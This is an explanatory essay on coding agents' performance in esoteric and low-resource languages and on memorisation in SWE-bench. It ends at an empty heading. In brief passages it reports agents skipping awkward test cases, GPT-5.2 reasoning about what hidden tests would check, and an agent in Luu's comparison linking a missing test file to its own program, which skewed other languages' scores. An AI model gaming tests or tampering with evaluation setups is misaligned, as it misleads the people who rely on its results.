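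Brainfuck was designed to be difficult. *A Brief Introduction to Esoteric Languages* traces Brainfuck and Befunge to FALSE, a 1993 language whose designer wanted the smallest possible compiler and code that was really hard to understand. Brainfuck took those aims further, while Befunge went in a different direction. Sharma and Chopra also give the deliberately exotic syntax as a reason for the low scores, one they consider more important than the lack of training data.

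In an appendix, they respond to the objection that the gap comes from difficulty. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't push a frontier model's accuracy into single digits, since AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new algorithms. But the models' Python results already show that they can solve the 80 problems. The open question is whether Brainfuck turns an easy problem into long, error-prone bookkeeping, and a good Olympiad score has little bearing on that.

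Their argument from Rust is better. Models do well in Rust even though it has less public code than Python, so a moderate shortage of training data seems to hurt performance little. But Rust's designers wanted people to use it, so going from Rust to Brainfuck makes the language both much rarer and much harder. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

Sharma and Chopra also cite a test of whether models could recognise convex functions. The models' scores fell gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, whereas scores in the esoteric languages dropped to zero after the easiest level. The researchers take the sudden drop as a sign that something other than depth caused it. But difficulty could also produce a sudden drop. If a model makes a mistake every few hundred characters, it will get a short Brainfuck program right fairly often and a program of several thousand characters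 almost never. Requiring all six tests to pass makes the drop steeper.

The comparison between Python and the esoteric languages therefore shows the combined effect of how rare the languages are and how awkward they are to write. Among the five languages, awkwardness seems to explain better than rarity why the models did better in some than in others.

### The same problems with files, an interpreter and more attempts

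In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six agents, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session, in a folder where it could write files and run commands. It could run its programs on its own inputs any number of times, and files from earlier problems stayed available for later ones. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and saw how many of the six tests each one passed but not the tests themselves.

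The table shows how many of 80 problems the agents solved in each language, with the language's count of tagged repositories in brackets. The first row is GPT-5.4's best result with any of the five prompting strategies in the original study.

| Model | Brainfuck (2,028) | Befunge-98 (86) | Whitespace (125) | Shakespeare (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh, original study | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
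| GPT-5.4 xhigh, as an agent | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 64 | 80 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 11 | 71 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 65 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 2 |

When Sharma and colleagues repeated each session twice, the scores changed by at most two problems. The harness doesn't explain much of the variation in scores either. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode, but moving Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode for Brainfuck and Befunge-98 lowered their scores by only one or two problems each. The Kimi row needs some caution because the study lists its model identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model.

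GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them. It had also received feedback in the original study, and the feedback that Sharma and Chopra document included the expected output of each test, which the agents did not get. But in that study it had nowhere to run its own experiments and keep what it had built.

Sharma and Chopra had published the "hidden" tests with the dataset, but the rules forbade agents from searching the web. Looking up the tests would also be an odd explanation for the results, since it would not require the elaborate programs the strongest agents built.

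The table also suggests that scarcity is a less important cause of the differences between these languages. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four, yet five of the six agents did worst in it, alone or tied with one other language. All six did at least as well in Whitespace as in any other language. Whitespace has instructions for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers, so once an agent could use a script to write the invisible characters, the remaining work resembled programming a simple calculator. The zero in the original study therefore can't have come only from ignorance of Whitespace.

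The agents' scores differed far more on the four esoteric languages than on ordinary programming tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real Python projects, their published scores ranged from 73.0% to 79.6%. On the esoteric languages, their averages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5.4 on the Python fixes but 88 points behind it on the esoteric languages. A good score on well-covered tasks was a poor predictor of these agents' performance on thinly covered ones.

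### Writing Brainfuck by writing Python

Without being prompted to, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and they were short. The program to repeat a line of input was five characters long. Its first attempt at adding two integers was 1,884 characters long and failed the tests. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character program that passed. It reused the library for the rest of the session.

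Such a library keeps track of the pointer. If a is in cell 2 and b is in cell 7, an instruction in Python to add b to a might produce

`>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]<<<<<`

which is the addition program from before with five moves in place of each single one. The agent no longer has to count the moves, because Python does, and it can refer to the cells by name. It can then combine such pieces into larger ones, such as a routine that adds two numbers digit by digit. When a program fails, the agent corrects the Python function and generates the Brainfuck again, instead of hunting for a missing `<` among thousands of symbols.

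The library also grows more useful over a session. In a separate run under looser rules, Opus 4.6 built its solution to a least common multiple problem from routines it already had for multiplication and the greatest common divisor. Together, these routines took up too many cells, so the model switched to an order of calculation that kept the numbers smaller.

This is the same approach as writing a few lines of Python to decode a cipher. The relevant training data is again Python, along with programs that generate code. People have also been writing translators into Brainfuck for many years, so the training data may well have included the idea itself.

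### When Sharma and colleagues forbade it

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the code directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, down from 79, a drop of 62.5 percentage points. Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64, a drop of 46 points. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the generators somewhat. Sharma and colleagues enforced the rule by taking away the agents' command line, so the agents also couldn't use it for other things, such as running a program on dozens of inputs with a script. A test that kept the command line and rejected only generated code would have been informative.

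Even so, 29 is far more than the 5 Brainfuck problems that GPT-5.4 solved at best in the original study, where it also had to write the Brainfuck itself. It probably improved because it could run more experiments, choose its own inputs and look back at earlier solutions. GPT-5.4 solved about 6% of the Brainfuck problems with a few rounds of feedback, 36% with a workspace but no generators, and 99% with a workspace and generators.

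The models could also write the generator in familiar languages other than Python. With JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, Opus 4.6 did a little worse, solving 55, while GPT-5.4 did about as well, solving 79.

The role of generators in Whitespace is less clear. On the study's website, Sharma and colleagues write that the agents solve problems in Whitespace and Shakespeare without building a generator, and that the ban barely affected results in those languages. But in the paper, they describe Opus 4.6 writing an 84-line generator for Whitespace before it attempted the first problem. That generator may have been convenient but unnecessary. The strong evidence for metaprogramming comes from Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and they limit their claim to those two languages.

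### Advice compared with working code

The weaker agents might have failed because they did not come up with the idea of a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based on Opus 4.6's sessions. The advice for Brainfuck was to treat Python as a compiler, and it listed the functions to write, explained how to store numbers as separate digits and recommended a range of test inputs. In a second condition, the agents also received a small library of working code, which contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

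| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely helped, but with the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's unaided Brainfuck score, and GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 5 problems to solving 53. These two agents could evidently design a solution from working parts but couldn't reliably build the parts. Haiku 4.5 couldn't do either. According to Sharma and colleagues, agents that failed after receiving advice usually accepted the strategy, then wrote a faulty generator, skipped the awkward test cases or corrected the generated code by hand.

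The library supplied component steps but no finished solutions. Those steps were enough for two of the three agents, which counts against the idea that an agent can succeed only where it has seen something close to the whole answer.

GPT-5.4 mini's gain of 53 problems with the Befunge-98 library is harder to explain. The library contained only a simulator for checking programs, with no functions for generating code, and the agents could already run the real interpreter as often as they wanted. The simulator's source code may have helped by serving as a manual, since it sets out in Python exactly what each Befunge-98 command does.

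Sharma and colleagues varied the number of times agents could test their code in an interpreter, from three runs per problem to unlimited. With more runs, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5, the weakest agent, stayed near the bottom in both languages regardless of the number of runs. Opus 4.6, the strongest, solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.6, because a working library reduces the tokens needed for each later problem.

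Esoteric languages are in some ways easy for an agent to work with, because they have complete documentation and a failed run does no harm. The company's deployment tool from earlier may have no manual, and running it thirty times to see what happens could take a service offline. The results with GPT-5.4 are therefore good evidence about unfamiliar languages that an agent can experiment with freely, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar systems in general.

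The problems in the four languages are now too easy to rank agents stronger than GPT-5.4, which missed only one in the June study. A model trained after the benchmark's release may also have seen its problems and tests. Sharma and Chopra have scheduled an update for 1 November 2026 that will add at least 40 private problems and possibly another language.

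## One program in many working languages

Brainfuck is rare and deliberately hard to write, so scores in it can't isolate the effect of rarity on an agent's performance. Low-resource languages make a fairer test of that effect. Banks still run on COBOL and weather forecasts on Fortran, but people have published much less code in these languages than in Python. In October 2026, OpenAI released scores for several of its models on building the same program in 20 languages. An older model averaged 26.8% and a newer one averaged 87.4%. But the rarer languages OpenAI highlighted gained about as much as the rest, so the differences between languages hardly changed.

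### A database engine in 20 languages

In MultiLangBench, a benchmark from OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, an agent has to build a database engine from scratch in a given language. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a widely used program for storing and looking up data. Each test gives the finished engine a starting database and a query, then compares the result with SQLite's, according to TuttoTech's *OpenAI vuole aiutare le banche ad abbandonare COBOL* (2026).

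Suppose the database lists three bank accounts: Ana has 250, Ben has 40 and Carla has 90. The query is `SELECT name FROM accounts WHERE balance > 50 ORDER BY balance`. The engine has to read the accounts, parse the query, leave out Ben and put Carla before Ana. The tests check only the answer, so the same tests work for engines written in COBOL and Fortran.

Playtech's *GPT-6.1 Sol face un salt uriaș în programare* gives the averages and the scores for four of the languages that OpenAI describes as low-resource. The row for the other 16 is calculated from these figures.

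| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% | 61.2 |
| Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% | 62.1 |
| OCaml | 25.6% | 85.8% | 60.2 |
| Visual Basic | 27.5% | 89.4% | 61.9 |
| Average of the other 16 | 28.2% | 88.6% | 60.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 26.8% | 87.4% | 60.6 |

Scores in these languages don't consistently fall as public code gets scarcer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly above its overall average in Visual Basic, and its OCaml score was less than three points below its average for the other 16 languages. Some of those 16 may also be rare, which would lower their average and hide part of the effect of scarcity. But if a shortage of public code were the main obstacle, the Visual Basic score should have been well below average.

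Astra gained most of the points the older model had missed, but the rarer languages didn't catch up with the others. COBOL was 17.3 points behind the other 16 languages with the older model and 16.5 points behind with Astra. It was the only language in which Astra scored below 83%. The simplest explanation for such an even gain is that Astra is better at building large programs in general. If it had mainly filled gaps in its knowledge of COBOL and Fortran, it should have improved more in those two languages than in the others.

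The size of the gain is uncertain. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) points out that OpenAI designed the test and that no independent group has validated the results, although the code is on GitHub for others to run. The pass rates may also exaggerate differences in skill, because tests of a single program tend to fail together. For example, if an engine can't read the starting database, it fails every query, however good the rest of its code is.

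The two models may differ in tier as well as generation. Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) describes Sol as the middle model in OpenAI's current range and Astra as the flagship. If Sol was also the middle model in the GPT-5.6 family, the table compares an older mid-range model with a newer flagship. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the new models, averaged 40.3%. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at less than a quarter of the cost, but less than half as high as Astra.

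### What makes COBOL hard besides its rarity

COBOL was already difficult for models in 2024, on much smaller problems. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* describes COBOLEval, a COBOL version of the HumanEval Python problems. Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?* reports that GPT-4 solved 8.9% of COBOLEval's 146 problems with one attempt at each. About half of GPT-4's programs didn't compile.

Part of the difficulty is COBOL's design. A Python list grows as a program adds to it, but a COBOL programmer has to reserve the space in advance. In one COBOLEval problem, the line `05 L-NUMBERS OCCURS 100 TIMES` reserves space for 100 numbers. Text has a fixed length too, and Silicon notes that COBOL has no local variables, so a programmer declares all of a program's working storage in one place. These rules suit a payroll with fixed columns, but a database engine has to handle text of any length and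 queries inside other queries, so its COBOL version probably needs a lot of bookkeeping that Python does automatically.

COBOL's last place in MultiLangBench could therefore come from scarce training data, the language being poorly suited to the task, or both. Visual Basic, by contrast, handles text of varying length easily, and its modern version shares its libraries with C#, a much more common language. An agent that knows how to do something in C# often needs only to change the syntax to do it in Visual Basic. A count of public Visual Basic code would miss all of the C# examples the agent can draw on.

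### Translating COBOL into other languages

OpenAI also tested whether its models could translate existing COBOL programs into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust, which requires the agent to read the rare language and write a common one. Hidden tests compare the new program's output with the original's byte for byte, and a translation counts only if it passes every test.

COBOL's arithmetic shows why this is strict. Suppose a program calculates 2.5% interest on a balance of 123.45 and stores the result with two decimal places. The exact answer is 3.08625, but COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer asks for rounding, so it stores 3.08. A translation that rounds runs without error but stores 3.09, so it fails.

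At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol translated 86.6% of the programs correctly, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With more effort, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 97.9%. The all-or-nothing rule makes small differences look large, so the older model's low score doesn't mean it could hardly read COBOL. Suppose, for illustration, that each program has 20 independent tests. A model that passes each test 86.4% of the time would pass all 20 for only 5.4% of programs, while one that passes each test 99.9% of the time would do so for 98%.

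This result is even harder for outsiders to check than the MultiLangBench scores. Online Tech Tips notes that OpenAI hasn't published the test cases and that the comparison leaves out GPT-6 Sol, the model GPT-6.1 Sol replaced. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has its own code-migration benchmark, including COBOL to Java. The nine lowest-ranked models on it, among them Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored under 7%, so a high score for one company's model is little evidence of how other companies' models would do.

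OpenAI says that production use still needs expert review and testing against a system's business rules, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*. In an old bank system, some of those rules may exist only in the code, with no manual and nobody left who remembers them. This is another form of poor documentation, and training on more public COBOL would not make up for it.

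### A decoder written from its specification

In August 2026, Dan Luu's *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* described a smaller independent test. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a complete decoder for zstd, a file compression format, in many languages. They had the official specification and a list of its known errors, but couldn't use the internet or see the tests. The task and its documentation were the same for every language.

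Luu compared each language's popularity on GitHub with the agents' results and found a weak to moderate correlation. Agents tended to write more correct decoders in popular languages, and at lower cost. If "weak to moderate" means a coefficient between about 0.2 and 0.5, popularity would account for 4% to 25% of the variation in scores, which makes it a poor guide to how agents will do in any one language.

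The ranking also depended on how much reasoning the model did. At medium effort, the better-known dynamic languages, such as Python, did better and cost less than static ones. A static language's compiler checks data types before the program runs, while a dynamic language checks them as the program runs. At ultra effort, the results were mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. Luu had guessed beforehand, with 60% confidence, that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort because agents would find out about their mistakes sooner, and the results fit that guess loosely at best.

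Assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, did badly, as did relatively obscure languages. Assembly's low score is no surprise, since a person would also take much longer using it. The result for obscure languages contrasts with an earlier comparison by another blogger, in which J, an extremely terse language, used the fewest tokens, averaging 70 compared with 109 for Clojure. Problems that short involve little more than printing an answer, and Luu found no comparable advantage for obscure languages on the larger task.

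### Ten puzzle parts in 12 languages

Advent of Code, a yearly set of programming puzzles, is a much easier test. In a blog post, Thomas reports a February 2026 comparison in which ten models each solved the same ten parts of the 2025 puzzles in 12 languages. Each model worked as an agent in its own folder, with extended reasoning turned off. A model's result in a language counted as perfect only if every answer was right on the first try.

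Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in any language, so coverage made no measurable difference to their success at this level of difficulty. The other eight models made no mistakes in Python or Ruby, but each failed at least once in four or more other languages.

| Language | Models with a perfect score, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Python, Ruby | 10 |
| Haskell, Java, Rust | 7 |
| Racket | 6 |
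| Clojure, F# | 5 |
| Elixir, ReScript | 4 |
| Elm, OCaml | 4 or 5 |

The post's summary gives four for Elm and OCaml, but its list of each model's failures leaves five. The post attributes the pattern to how common each language is in public code. That explanation fits Python but not Java, which did no better than Haskell despite being far more widely used. Of the 35 failures that the post ties to a particular puzzle, 23 came in the second part of the first day's puzzle. With one run per model and language, a different puzzle in its place could easily have changed the order.

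Models did much better in ReScript, a language that compiles to JavaScript, when they were given a short guide to it. One model out of ten finished every part without help, and seven did with the 150-line guide in their instructions. Four of those seven never needed a second try. In an earlier run without the guide, Kimi K2.5 had put whole solutions in ReScript's wrapper for raw JavaScript, so it was solving the puzzles in JavaScript, which it could already write. No model did this with the guide.

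### When the tasks change along with the language

Many multilingual benchmarks use real bugs from public projects, so the tasks differ from one language to another. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), agents write a test that reproduces a reported bug. Python was above the overall average in all 12 combinations of method and model, which fits the rule about coverage. But C++, one of the most heavily documented languages in the world, was below average in all 12. Even the best combination overall, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, scored only 52.5% on C++. The paper acknowledges that the low C++ scores may be partly due to the particular bugs in the benchmark.

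An older result from SWE-bench Multilingual has the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, fixed 43% of the bugs overall, doing best in Rust and worst in C and C++. According to the page reporting this result, the tasks may simply be harder in some languages. Scores have since become too high to be much use for comparing languages. LLM Reference lists 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, from Anthropic's own testing on 300 problems in nine languages. That leaves about ten failures, far too few to rank the languages.

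The same caution applies to *AutoCodeBench* (2025), which covers 20 languages, including less common ones such as Elixir and Racket. A language model generates the benchmark's problems from existing code in different languages. If agents score higher in Elixir than in Python, they may be better at Elixir, or the Elixir problems may be easier.

*Multi-LCB* (2026), a benchmark from the ICLR conference, avoids this by posing the same competition problems in 12 languages. It also keeps the problems' release dates, so testers can leave out those that a model may have seen in training. However, it selects languages partly for their popularity. Even the least common, such as Scala and Kotlin, have plenty of public code compared with COBOL, so the benchmark is better for comparing well-covered languages than for testing the effect of scarcity.

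Agents' results in different languages aren't fully comparable even when the task is the same. Vaughan (2026) describes a study in which agents wrote chess engines in many languages. Engines in mainstream compiled languages were rated 1,900 to 2,200, while one in the database language SQL was rated about 1,120. A chess engine plays better if it can look further ahead in the time it has, so a flawless engine can still lose if it is written in a slow language. The ratings therefore reflect both the quality of the agent's code and the speed of the language.

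Sometimes the fault is in the scoring. In another comparison, Luu investigated why Rust programs had failed some tests and found that one test tried to run a file that didn't exist. A later agent, working in Go, created a link from that missing file to its own program. Every language scored after that passed or failed according to the Go program. Rust looked worse only because it was scored before the link existed.

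The ranking of languages may also differ between agents. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) has 2,590 tasks from 58 projects in five languages, and its ranking of methods changes with the language. It also finds that models write more correct functions when they can see related functions from the same file. An agent working on an existing OCaml project therefore has some examples to follow, even if there are few online. An agent starting from nothing, as in MultiLangBench, has only the code it writes itself.

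### Practice instead of public examples

Luu suggests that results are poor in obscure languages because AI companies probably make few training environments for them. On this view, performance depends on how much a model has practised a language in post-training, and practice can make up for a lack of public code. Luu didn't test this and can't see what OpenAI trained on. The correlation with GitHub popularity doesn't show whether practice or public code explains the results, because companies have good reason to build training environments for the languages that most of their customers use.

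Models have improved with extra training on rare languages. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, used code in common languages to make training data for rarer ones. The start-up behind COBOLEval adapted Code Llama, an open model, to COBOL, and the share of problems solved by the 34-billion-parameter version rose from 2.1% to 10.3%. These were small models, and the COBOL score was still low.

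COBOL is a good test of Luu's idea because it has little public code but many wealthy users. Engadget reports that feedback from developers and business customers guided OpenAI's work on it. If OpenAI had responded by giving the model a lot of practice in COBOL and little in other languages, COBOL should have gained more than the rest in MultiLangBench. It gained 61.2 points, about the same as the 60.4 gained by the 16 languages that the table doesn't name individually.

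That counts against an effort on COBOL alone, but not against practice in all 20 languages. Such practice would be fairly easy to set up. SQLite can supply the right answer to any query, so MultiLangBench's scoring method would also work as a training environment for any language in which the program can run. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) proposed a single training environment for every programming language, arguing that the shortage of pre-training data is not the only obstacle for rare ones. You'd expect an even gain if OpenAI did something similar, or if Astra had practised long projects mostly in Python and the skill carried over to other languages.

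More public code is the least likely explanation, because the supply of published COBOL can't have grown much between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while the pass rate rose more than sixfold. OpenAI attributes the improvement to its "latest model advances", which doesn't identify the cause. To find it, a company could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise COBOL, then run both on MultiLangBench. If practice in COBOL itself matters, the copy that had it should close some of the 16-point gap.

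## Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

Outside researchers can't train two copies of a closed model to compare them, but they can make a rough comparison using its training cutoff. If a website publishes similar problems every month, the model may have trained on solutions to the older ones but not on solutions to problems published after its cutoff. A sudden drop in the pass rate at that date suggests that memorised solutions were helping. In 2023, GPT-4's results on programming puzzles fitted this pattern. Later models have memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard test of coding agents, though it is harder to say how much of their score depends on this.

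### Puzzles from before and after September 2021

In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this on a much larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and more than 800 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. Of these, 1,378 Codeforces problems and 73 Project Euler problems were published after September 2021, the training cutoff for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

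For each problem, Roberts and colleagues counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned its name or number. They then estimated how the models' pass rate (here, the share of a problem's tests that a model passed) depended on that count and on the problem's difficulty, separately for problems from before and after the training cutoff.

Among Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions on GitHub. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions (about 2.7 times as many, if the logarithm is natural) raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. This is a small effect that would raise a 20% pass rate to only 20.7%. For problems from after the cutoff, the number of mentions had no effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for earlier problems. Harder problems had lower pass rates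 both before and after the cutoff.

This is better evidence than a fall in the score alone, which could mean that the site's problems had become harder. If GPT-4 did well on popular problems because they were clearer or more conventional, it should also have done well on popular new ones. It didn't, so it had most likely trained on the solutions. Roberts and colleagues still caution that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both the models' exposure to a problem and their performance on it.

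On Project Euler problems from before the cutoff, the link between GitHub mentions and pass rate was much stronger, enough to raise a pass rate of 20% to 27%. GPT-4 had to give the final number without writing a program, so for many of these problems its best chance was probably to recall the answer. Neither model solved any of the 73 problems from after the cutoff, so the results can't show whether GitHub mentions mattered for those.

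### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

An agent that can run and correct its program depends less on a memorised answer, so results for GPT-4 answering once don't directly apply to it. Most of the evidence about memorisation in agents concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue's text and the code as it was before the developers fixed it, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. The projects are popular, and the original fixes are public.

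In mid-2025, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. In one issue, the class `RidgeClassifierCV` in the machine-learning library scikit-learn rejects the argument `store_cv_values`. A model that has never seen this issue could still guess the right file if it has learned where scikit-learn keeps its ridge regression code. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked about issues from outside the benchmark, where such guesses should work about as well.

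The table gives the share of files the models named correctly. The averages are calculated from the scores in the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | OpenAI o3 | Average of ten models | Average, no path in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 64% | 57% |
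| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised both particular issues and the general habits of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. On newer issues from the same projects, the models did no better on average than on issues from projects outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and pandas. Unusual familiarity with how the 12 projects are organised should have helped with the newer issues too.

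The newer issues are an imperfect test of the cutoff, though. Most date from after the collection of SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, but some of the models had much later cutoffs, so their training data may have included a few of the "new" fixes. New bugs in a mature project may also be in less obvious places.

In another test, Liang and colleagues checked whether models could reproduce the original developers' code changes exactly. They gave the models the lines just before a changed passage, with no description of the bug. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini, the lowest scorer, did so in 11.7%. These figures probably overstate memorisation somewhat, because a short change may be easy to guess from the surrounding code.

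Knowing the right file may give an agent a useful head start, but the agent can search the project anyway. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. GPT-5 could have remembered the location from training, but the issues could equally have made it obvious.

### Why faulty tests reward a model that remembers the fix

A model benefits most from remembering the original fix when the tests are unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

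The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, is a test that requires a detail of the original code that the issue never mentions. One issue is a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. Suppose two agents each write a working fix. If one calls its function `read_type_hint`, the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams. If the other uses `get_annotation` because it learned the name from its training data, it passes. The benchmark then scores the second agent as more able, although the agents differ only in what they memorized.

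In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for things the issue didn't request. For example, a single change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs. The benchmark task describes only one of them but tests for all three. A model that remembers the whole change would know to fix the other two.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django, the web framework in question, added this parameter in about version 4.1, and decided to implement it because the hidden tests would check for new behaviour. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the fix itself, so this is partly ordinary knowledge of Django, but of a later version than the one used in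 the task.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, trying different ways to elicit what they had memorized. All three could reproduce at least some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash output the full text of one fix after GPT-5 supplied only the task's ID number. These examples don't show how often this happens, and GPT-5 had access to the answers, although a second model checked that it hadn't disclosed too much.

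If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks without knowing the original fix, the highest possible score without that knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. In the comparison with esoteric languages, six agents had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified but very different ones on the unfamiliar languages. Memory of the same public fixes and a ceiling of about 84% would both narrow the differences between SWE-bench scores, so the agents may have differed more in ordinary Python work than those scores suggest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

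### The same bugs in disguised projects

The audit doesn't show how many points memory adds to a score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by changing how the projects look but not how they behave. They paraphrased the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug while preserving its behavior, including the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere, while names from other libraries stayed the same. Chen and colleagues ran the original tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

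The agents all used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness with a command line, and could take up to 250 actions per task.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | +62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | +116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 42.3% | +81% |
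| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | +8% |

Gemini's score fell the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming caused most of the decline. By itself it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while paraphrasing the issue lowered scores by at most two.

Most of the extra work was searching. In one Django task with the original names, the agent searched for the method name given in the issue, found it in the expected folder and finished in 37 actions. With the names changed, it took 217 actions to write the same fix. DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored more than the two GPT models to begin with and lost fewer points than either, which suggests that an agent can make up for some unfamiliarity with more effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took even more actions and still lost the most points, though on tasks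 chosen because they showed signs of memorisation.

Renaming might make a project harder to understand, since "ledger" is a worse name for a database query than "query". To check this, Chen and colleagues took 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All the tasks were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the renaming.

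Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the disguise removes familiarity without adding difficulty. But the sample is so small that chance could hide a loss like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of the tasks it had been solving. The same proportion here would be only four or five tasks. The number of actions is more convincing evidence, as it rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones.

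GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on old tasks and 17.3% on new ones. Memory may not explain the whole gap of 30 points, because the new tasks come from different projects and may well be harder. The disguise accounts for 11 of those points, but this is not a clean measure of memorised answers. The true benefit of memory could be larger, because a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can still use it when the names have changed. But some of the 11 points come from knowing Django, which would help just as much with a new Django bug, so that part of the score reflects useful ability for a user who works on Django.

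### Looking up the fix during the test

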